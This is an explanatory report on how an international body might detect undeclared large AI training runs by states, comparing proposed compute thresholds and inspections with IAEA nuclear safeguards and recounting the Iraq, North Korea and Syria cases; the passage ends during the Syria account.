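# Investigating undeclared development of large AI models: international verification and the precedent of nuclear inspection

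## What undeclared AI training is and what an investigator would have to find

Undeclared training means training an AI model without reporting it when an international agreement requires the report. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists. No treaty limits the size of AI models, and no international body has the right to enter a data centre and find out what its machines have been doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, have drafted one of several proposed agreements. Theirs would restrict the scale of training and be led by the United States and China.

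Such proposals need outside checks because rivals will not limit themselves on trust alone. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that it is rational for either side to hold back only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A limit that one party can secretly ignore may leave the honest party worse off than no limit.

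### Training runs, chips and data centres

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that sets their values. The model predicts a piece of text or other data, and the software measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over an enormous body of data, usually for weeks or months.

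The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. For models that process text there is a handy approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the software calculates the correction. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), or 36 followed by 24 zeros.

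Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. It is a common unit for comparing computing power, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. A single H100 at full speed would need about 1,150 years for the run just described, and 20,000 would need three weeks. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so seven or eight weeks is more realistic for 20,000 chips. The chips sit in a data centre, a building or campus that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections.

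Two features of this process make an investigator's work harder. First, the same chips also run finished models for customers, and a hall of chips looks much the same whether it is answering questions or training a new model. Second, the product is a file. At two bytes per parameter, the example model takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. Once the run is over, the operator can carry the model away and give the chips other work. Investigators who arrive after that would have to look for traces of the training, and there might be nothing left on the site to seize or weigh.

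### Why proposals limit computation

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. It is an indirect way to control a dangerous model, but the more direct ways are worse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI* that researchers cannot yet examine a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove to another party what it can do. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, so a state that agreed to give up a training method could keep a copy on a memory stick.

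The Board, a group of independent scientists, prefers computation for several reasons. The most advanced models need a great deal of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical things that outsiders can detect, count and withhold. Chip production is also unusually concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board adds that the power to withhold chips makes them politically contested, since some countries already restrict their export.

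The weakness of a threshold set in FLOP is that it measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, that a state could prove beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of operations without settling whether the rule addressed the original worry. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability.

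Legislators have still adopted thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of advanced AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later rounds of training towards the total. The example model above would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one. Both laws start from the developer's own figures, and neither forbids training above its threshold. They also wouldn't help anyone find a secret government project in another country.

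### Three kinds of violation

Baker and colleagues focus on "large-scale" use of AI chips, meaning thousands of chips for several months. They distinguish confirming what parties have declared from ruling out undeclared work, which they say could happen in three places: known data centres, hidden data centres, and large collections of chips scattered over many sites.

A state can train an undeclared model without building a new site by using a data centre it has already declared. Suppose it lists a site with 50,000 chips and reports that they all serve a chatbot, but uses 20,000 of them to train a model above the threshold. Investigators already know where the site is, so they would have to find a gap between the work the chips did and the work the operator has accounted for. The operator may also be innocent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another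 jurisdiction, and in that case the violator is a customer, who may have spread the work over several accounts.

A party could hide a data centre by building a new site, or converting a factory or tunnel, and leaving it off the list of declared sites. It would still have to obtain thousands of chips without leaving a record of where they went, and to power, cool and staff the building. Any of these might reveal the site. Finding it would be strong but not quite conclusive evidence of undeclared training, because somebody may have left it off the list by mistake, or its chips may be used for something else, such as weather forecasting. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips had computed.

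Distributed training does not need a large building. The violator trains one model on networked chips at many separate sites, each of which may be small enough that the agreement does not require anyone to declare it. An inspector who visited one site might see an ordinary server room, which would prove very little by itself. The investigator would have to show that the sites were exchanging updates to the same model.

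A determined party could combine these methods, for instance by training most of a model at a hidden site and finishing it on declared chips.

### Checking a declaration and searching for what is missing

Inspectors checking a declaration start with a list of sites, from which they can draw a sample. If a state declares 40 data centres and has lied about four of them, inspectors who pick ten at random have a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, though they might not recognise the lie when they visit. They can work out in advance how many visits they need for the confidence they want. The host state has a reason to help, since it wants others to believe its declaration.

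A search for undeclared sites has no list to draw from. The area to cover is the whole territory of the state, and possibly that of its friends, and the host gains nothing by pointing out the right door. It is also hard to know when to stop, because an empty-handed search is weak evidence. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a hidden site exists, and *d* the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a site exists is

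*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If investigators initially put the chance of undeclared training at one in ten, and their search had an even chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers their estimate only to one in 19. If the search had a nine in ten chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers the estimate to one in 91. But the chance of detection, *d*, is itself a guess, because it depends on how well the other side hides things, which the investigators do not know.

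Baker and colleagues describe power meters and network taps that could record what a cluster of chips is doing, but these devices work only in buildings where someone has installed them. Declarations help investigators search for undeclared sites, because a warehouse full of AI chips is suspicious only if there is a list on which it should appear.

### The steps of an investigation

An imagined case shows how these pieces would fit together. An agreement is in force, and a chip maker's records show that 20,000 chips went to a trading company that cannot now produce them. This is an indication, a first sign that something may be wrong. Other possible indications include a satellite image, a tip from an engineer or a report from another government's intelligence service.

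The international body's staff then analyse the shipment, looking for innocent explanations (a resale, a bankruptcy, a clerical error) and comparing it with whatever else they know. They might find that an aluminium works in the same region has been drawing a great deal of power although it no longer makes aluminium. That would give inspectors a place and a period of time to investigate, which is much more useful than a general suspicion about a country.

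The body then requests access. It would probably ask for an explanation first, and for entry if the explanation was poor. The state may agree, refuse, or propose a date six weeks away. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. The other parties could then act on a refusal, but they still wouldn't know whether a model exists.

If the state agrees to an inspection, inspectors might count the chips, examine records of past work and interview the staff, while the host tries to protect unrelated military and commercial secrets. Delay matters because an operator can delete records far more quickly than it can dismantle a building.

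Somebody must then reach a finding. The evidence may show a violation or clear the state, but it may well do neither. The agreement would have to specify who decides and how much proof is enough. The last step is the response, which could range from a demand that the state declare the site to sanctions, or a decision by other parties that the limits no longer bind them. Real cases would be less orderly, since an inspection may turn up a new indication and send the staff back to analysis.

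### The position in December 2026

In the second half of 2026 there were several calls for AI limits or safeguards that outsiders could check. In July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed slowing the pace at which companies improve their models. The last part of his plan, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with attention to how hard it is to verify compliance. He called a halt "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A slower pace may be harder for an investigator to police than a halt, because large training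 runs would continue legally and finding one would not in itself prove a violation.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four aims is to let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

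The Paris Call of 9 November lists verification among the matters that need "tangible and immediate results" (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). Six countries and ten companies signed at the outset, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, and the declaration sets no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026)). The absence of the United States and China matters most for any inspection scheme. In early October President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents, but a hotline carries only what a government decides to report.

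People often call the missing inspectorate an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on whether checks built into computing hardware are feasible between rival states. The optimists it consulted thought such checks would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists called them a "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would need much less preparation, but the success of these methods would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were.

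## How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared facilities

The IAEA gets its powers from agreements it signs with individual states. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use. These agreements follow a 1972 template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Most of the template concerns facilities that states have declared. The agency added most of its tools for finding other facilities after 1991, when it learned how much it had missed in Iraq.

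### Checking what a state has declared

Safeguards begin with the accounts of nuclear material that the state must keep and the IAEA checks. Soon after its safeguards agreement takes effect, the state reports all the nuclear material it holds. It divides its plants into accounting zones, called material balance areas, and reports what enters and leaves each one. The operator periodically measures the material present, and inspectors compare the result with the accounts. A shortfall may mean that someone has diverted material, or only that the measurements were imprecise.

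A state must give the IAEA design information for a new facility before nuclear material arrives, including the layout, the capacity and the route the material will take. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the drawings. They use the design to choose "strategic points", places where they can learn enough about the whole plant from measurements and instruments.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. An unbroken seal on a container is evidence that nobody has opened it since the last inspection, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. A camera over a storage pond records any movement of fuel. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras, and its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field.

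The template limits routine inspections to the strategic points and the records. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle larger amounts of plutonium or of uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most others, although they may make some visits unannounced. The ceiling on routine inspection works out at 50 inspector-days a year per reactor. If a state objects to an inspector, the agency must propose another.

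### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. If a state lists three uranium stores with the right weight for each but leaves out a fourth, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors could weigh the contents of the three listed stores for years without discovering the fourth.

Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to *all* nuclear material in peaceful activities, which on its face includes material that the state has not declared. But the working rules tied inspections to what the state had declared. Under paragraph 30, the technical result of an inspection is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting zone, and the zones are based on design information that the state supplies. The ceilings on inspection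 also depend on the facilities and quantities that the state has reported, so a state that declared little received few visits.

Mining and ore processing lay outside these safeguards. A state could therefore mine its own uranium, enrich it in an undeclared plant, and still have flawless records at every declared site. Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declarations were correct, because their access and methods allowed little else. The discovery that Iraq had built a secret nuclear establishment alongside its declared one made it urgent to check whether declarations were also complete.

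### Special inspections

The 1972 template already gave the IAEA one way to look beyond declared sites. Under paragraph 73, the IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers that the information it has, including the state's explanations and the results of routine visits, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". This may be an extra visit to a declared plant or, more importantly for finding hidden facilities, a visit to a place that routine inspectors have no right to enter.

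Paragraph 77 requires the agency and the state to consult before the agency obtains extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the question can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, and then to arbitration. If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay, even while arbitration is under way.

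None of this can force a state to let inspectors in. If a state refuses, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, and report the state to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA has hardly ever used special inspections to look for hidden activity. North Korea refused the best-known request, in 1993. Requesting one looks like an accusation, and the Director General needs support from the governments on the agency's board, so staff have good reason to try milder measures first.

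### The Additional Protocol

The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), made it possible for inspectors to visit more places without a confrontation. A state may choose whether to accept a protocol, but if it does, it must declare more and allow this wider access.

In the wider declaration, the state must describe every building on each nuclear site, its uranium mines, and the factories that make specialised items such as rotor tubes for centrifuges. It must also declare its plans for the next ten years and any government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even research that uses no nuclear material. Every quarter it reports its exports of listed equipment, and if the agency asks, it must confirm imports that another state has reported. A hidden enrichment plant needs engineers, parts and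 ore, and each extra declaration is another account that the state must keep consistent with the others.

The extra visits are called complementary access. On a declared nuclear site, inspectors may ask to see any place, on a selective basis, to check for undeclared activity. At most other locations, they may ask for access only to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already on a site for other work, they can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency must give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

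The protocol limits what inspectors may do at a location that the state has never declared. If the IAEA names such a location, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples there. If the samples leave the question open, they may also look around and use radiation detectors. A state that "is unable" to let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at nearby locations or by other means. A state may also ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build a weapon.

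The IAEA uses complementary access regularly, which it could never do with special inspections. It made 183 such visits among its 3,011 field verifications in 2018, up from 140 visits in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

### Dust, satellite images and public information

Environmental samples are useful because plants that process uranium shed particles too small to see, which settle on walls, clothing and soil. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. A particle with 20 per cent must have come from enrichment somewhere, so a state that has declared no enrichment has to explain how it got there. The explanation may be innocent, for instance that the particle arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad.

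Uranium particles last because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and uranium-238 a much longer one. Many uranium compounds also barely dissolve in water, and dust lodges in cracks and ducts that cleaners do not reach. After the 1991 Gulf War, analysts found traces of uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at its nuclear facilities, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

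Uranium dust can remain at a site for many years after a programme ends. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, one of three undeclared locations in Iran that its inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes Varamin as part of an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s.

Inspectors still have to choose where to take swipe samples. The Additional Protocol allows sampling over a wide area, without a particular building in mind, but only once the IAEA's Board of Governors has approved the method. In 2023 the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples worldwide and bought 1,768 commercial satellite images. An image may show a new building missing from the state's site map, or construction that does not fit the declared purpose.

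Public information helps IAEA staff decide which places to examine more closely. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an internal database that searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and adds new items twice a day, including news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards it. This review takes the analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

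Some governments also volunteer trade data beyond what their agreements require, and some pass on information about other states. Krawec attributes much of the system's success to cross-checking a state's reports, the information inspectors collect and information from other sources. For example, one country may report selling special valves to another that has declared no plant that would use them. Neither report is suspicious by itself, but together they give the agency reason to ask what the valves are for.

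### The broader conclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers a wide range of information about a state's nuclear capabilities and adjusts its inspections to suit. It calls this the state-level approach, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. Once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state.

For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state has both, the agency may reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no indication of diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

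The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137, including Morocco for the first time, and was still evaluating whether undeclared activity existed in 61 others. According to a table from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the IAEA drew no conclusion at all for the remaining state. That state still used an old, simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material.

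By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. At the end of that year, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Another 12, including Iran, had signed one but not brought it into force. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed one.

A broader conclusion rests on finding no sign of a hidden plant, so it is only as reassuring as the agency's chance of noticing one. It is still a judgement about the whole country, which the methods used before 1991 could not have supported.

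The five recognised nuclear powers are a special case because they accept safeguards voluntarily. The IAEA's conclusion about them for 2024 covered material in only ten selected facilities, as JAEA's table shows. Each country's Additional Protocol contains only the measures that it chose as useful. Any serious AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China, which are both in this group, and the IAEA has very little experience of searching either country for things its government wants to hide.

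### Counterparts for AI

Krawec compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI and discusses three at length. She rates a public database of AI news, publications and chip shipments as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible because developers already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more. She gives a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low feasibility rating because no existing international body could demand it.

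These ratings describe how easy the tools would be to set up. The order would be nearly reversed if they were ranked by how well they would expose a cheat. A government hiding a data centre will not volunteer a report on it, and the database would help only if something about the project leaked. Compulsory inventories would at least give inspectors something to compare with the chip makers' sales.

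| Nuclear tool | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Krawec's inventory of chips and other hardware in a data centre | Uranium is the ingredient of a bomb, but a perfect count of chips leaves open what they have computed. |
| Design information | Plans of a data centre's power, cooling and network, which the operator files before the chips arrive | An operator can switch a hall from serving customers to training without altering the building. |
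| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident seals on chips and network equipment | A chip can train a forbidden model without anyone moving it or breaking a seal. |
| Special inspections | Entry to a suspected data centre that is not on the state's list | Consultation takes time, and the operator can use it to erase the evidence. |
| Complementary access | A visit to a data centre at a day's notice | A day is long enough to copy a model elsewhere and delete the records. |
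| Environmental sampling | Recovery of logs and deleted files from storage drives | An operator can overwrite or shred a drive, and training sheds no telltale dust. |
| Satellite images | Images of large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment | A data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are doing. |
| Open-source information | Krawec's public database | AI is a huge commercial business, so the few relevant items would sit among a great many innocent ones. |
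| The broader conclusion | A yearly finding that a state shows no sign of undeclared training | Nobody has an agreed inventory of the world's AI chips from which to start. |

The most serious of these differences is probably that AI development leaves nothing like the particles of nuclear material that inspectors can sample. A day's notice is tolerable in nuclear inspection partly because these particles can remain after a host removes the machines and scrubs the floor. An AI inspectorate that gave the same notice without a comparable form of lasting evidence would copy a weakness of nuclear inspection without the safeguard that offsets it.

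### Safeguards inside states and arms control between rivals

IAEA safeguards are only one of the nuclear precedents. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026) observe that AI thinkers often switch freely between two practices that have different purposes. In IAEA safeguards, which are "intra-state", an outside body checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. In arms control verification, which is "inter-state", the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping to its limits, for example on weapon numbers or tests.

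Arms control treaties use different methods of verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, required extremely intrusive inspections, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system is designed to detect explosions from a distance.

An agreement on AI might need both international safeguards and arms control verification. If a state has promised that no company on its territory will train a model above a compute threshold, an international body could check the companies much as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. A limit that the United States and China placed on each other would be arms control. Each would want to know what the other's government was doing and would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

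Panda and McKeon think that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though the available technology has limited it too. The 1963 test ban talks support their view. According to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government chose its number based on how much uncertainty it would accept, not on a technical result. There were other disagreements too, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests.

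### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. People do not always use the comparison to argue for restraint. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

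Panda and Christopher LaRoche, both nuclear policy specialists, criticised the analogy in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. In a passage that Gibbons quotes, they argue that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that people can generally use and improve. In a 2026 podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, they add that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before aiming for international frameworks. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a related argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, too different from nuclear technology for the analogy to be a sound basis for policy.

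Those who want to learn from the IAEA can answer some of these objections. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". On that view, one can study how inspectors handle access and uncertainty without believing that a model is like a warhead. Panda and McKeon themselves say verification is one of the areas where the troubled analogy offers useful guidance. Krawec similarly sets aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI" and examines the tools one by one, since several of them do not depend on radioactivity.

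Inspectors would be looking for the training of a model, which happens before any release, so the point about public release matters less to them than it first appears. No inspectorate can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download, which is a reason to look earlier. International inspection is also compatible with governing AI at home. INFCIRC/153 requires each state to run its own accounting system for nuclear material, and the IAEA's checks build on that system. A government would likewise need to know where its own AI chips were before it could declare them to anyone else.

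The objection that AI chips are general-purpose is harder to answer. Nuclear inspectors look for things with few innocent explanations, such as a speck of highly enriched uranium in a warehouse, whereas a hall of AI chips is an ordinary business asset. Compulsory declarations would make an undeclared hall suspicious, but they would not raise suspicion about a declared hall where forbidden work was going on.

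Powerful states might also refuse to accept inspections. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the bombing of Japan had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious before governments created the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might threaten international security. Daley adds that some arms control agreements rested on rough parity, with each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has little reason to let inspectors warn its rival.

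## What happened when inspectors suspected Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

Most knowledge about how to search for nuclear work that a government wants to hide comes from Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran. In Iraq, the inspectors arrived after a military defeat, backed by the coercive powers of the UN Security Council. In the other three, they needed the consent of the government they were investigating.

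### Iraq

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors went to Iraq about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre south-east of Baghdad, and found all of it there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium in other buildings at the centre, which routine inspectors had no right to enter, and the government was building enrichment plants elsewhere. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

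Inspectors began searching Iraq after it lost the Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, set ceasefire terms stricter than those any state faces under ordinary safeguards. Iraq had 15 days to declare its nuclear material and anything connected with nuclear weapons. It had to accept immediate inspection and give up whatever the resolution banned. The IAEA carried out the nuclear inspections, helped by a new UN Special Commission that could name further sites to visit. Trade sanctions stayed in place in the meantime.

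Iraq's first declarations left out the enrichment programme. The inspectors got their leads from a defector and from American intelligence, which had spotted Iraqi crews moving large equipment between sites. On 28 June 1991 guards at a military site near Fallujah refused to let an inspection team in. The team photographed a convoy of lorries leaving with the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

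The lorries were carrying parts of calutrons. A calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve than uranium-238 and lands in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War, then dropped the method as wasteful. Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive it. On 7 July, about three months after the ceasefire resolution, Iraq admitted to the programme.

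In September another team found papers on weapon design in Baghdad. When the team refused to hand them back, Iraqi officials kept it in a car park for four days. Iraq still kept part of its weapons work secret until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released a mass of documents and admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had started a crash programme to make one bomb from its reactor fuel, the same fuel that inspectors had been checking. The inspectors had not discovered this plan in four years of nearly unlimited access.

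The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, which gave them access to any site, record or person. By then the American and British governments were saying that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and two of their claims were specific enough to check.

One claim was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges. IAEA staff examined the specifications, the purchase records and Iraq's rocket factories, and found that the tubes suited an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq was already making. The other claim was that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The agency concluded that the letters behind this claim were forgeries after comparing them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government.

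Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the occupying powers, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

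This disagreement was partly about how much to infer from a search that found nothing. Suppose a government thought in November 2002 that there was a 50 per cent chance Iraq had revived its programme, and that inspectors with full access had an 80 per cent chance of finding a revived programme. By the formula given earlier, finding nothing should have lowered the government's estimate to one in six. A government that instead took the failure to find anything as proof that Iraq was hiding a programme well was assuming that the inspectors had almost no chance of finding one. That assumption was reasonable for the inspectors of the 1980s, but not for a team that knew Iraq's scientists and factories from seven years of earlier work.

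### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. Its first declaration, that May, listed an almost finished plant at Yongbyon called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said it had reprocessed some damaged reactor fuel there once, in 1990. Reprocessing means dissolving used fuel and separating out the plutonium, which leaves a large volume of radioactive waste.

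Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and by July the results did not fit the declaration. Hans Blix, then the agency's head, explained the problem to the Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The composition of the waste implied that North Korea had made plutonium it had not declared, and there also had to be waste from the declared plutonium that inspectors had not been shown. Blix compared the two to gloves that don't match, and said there ought to be another pair. The analysis also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but it did not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

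A laboratory can tell when plutonium was last reprocessed because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 at about 5 per cent a year. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. If batches that supposedly came from a single operation contain different proportions of americium, they were reprocessed at different times.

The agency then needed to find the missing waste. American satellite pictures suggested two places at Yongbyon. One was a building that two IAEA officials had visited in September 1992. Their hosts had told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. The other place looked like a waste store, and its layout resembled that of a waste site at Tuwaitha. Somebody had covered it with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

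Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The eight kilograms that the IAEA counts as roughly enough for a bomb would therefore leave about 1,600 cubic metres. Inspectors looked for the waste because it was far harder to hide than the plutonium. AI investigators would have a similar reason to look for chips and electricity use before a model.

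In late 1992 the agency first asked for an informal visit to both sites, which Blix thought would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection. It was willing to be persuaded that a suspected site was harmless, since its officials had visited another one that September and ruled it out as unrelated to nuclear work. North Korea did not agree to the visit, but did not refuse outright. On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, its first such request for an undeclared site.

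North Korea replied that the sites were military. It also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts and it could not then ignore relevant pictures. It offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples.

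The IAEA's Board of Governors saw the satellite pictures in a closed session and on 25 February called, without a vote, for access. On 10 March North Korea declined to receive inspectors, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Two days later it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, about nine months after the first mismatch and seven weeks after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

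In May the Council called on North Korea to comply. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal just before it would have taken effect, but it did not open the two sites. According to the IAEA's account in the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), inspectors went in that August to service the agency's surveillance equipment at declared plants, but could do only part of their work. In September North Korean officials demanded that the agency apologise and withdraw its resolutions. A state that refuses to show anything new may still tolerate instruments it has already accepted. This is useful, but the instruments at declared plants would not have settled the question about the plutonium.

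In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors measure the rods, and some of the evidence was lost. The agency had insisted on being present when the fuel was changed because the measurements could have shown how long the rods had been inside and whether an earlier load had gone missing.

An agreement with the United States later that year froze the declared plants and, according to the IAEA, kept inspectors in the country continuously, but it did not resolve the original mismatch. In 1996 Blix still reported no progress on preserving the information the agency needed to check the 1992 declaration (UN (1996)). North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA returned for a time under a 2007 deal but has had no access since April 2009, according to its 2022 report, quoted by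 Hiroshima for Peace. The world learned about North Korea's uranium enrichment programme in November 2010 because North Korea revealed it, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011).

### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. Other governments told the IAEA only afterwards that it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, which Syria had built with North Korean help and not yet loaded with nuclear material. By the end of October Syria had cleared and levelled the site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) expresses regret that nobody had shared the information in time, and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

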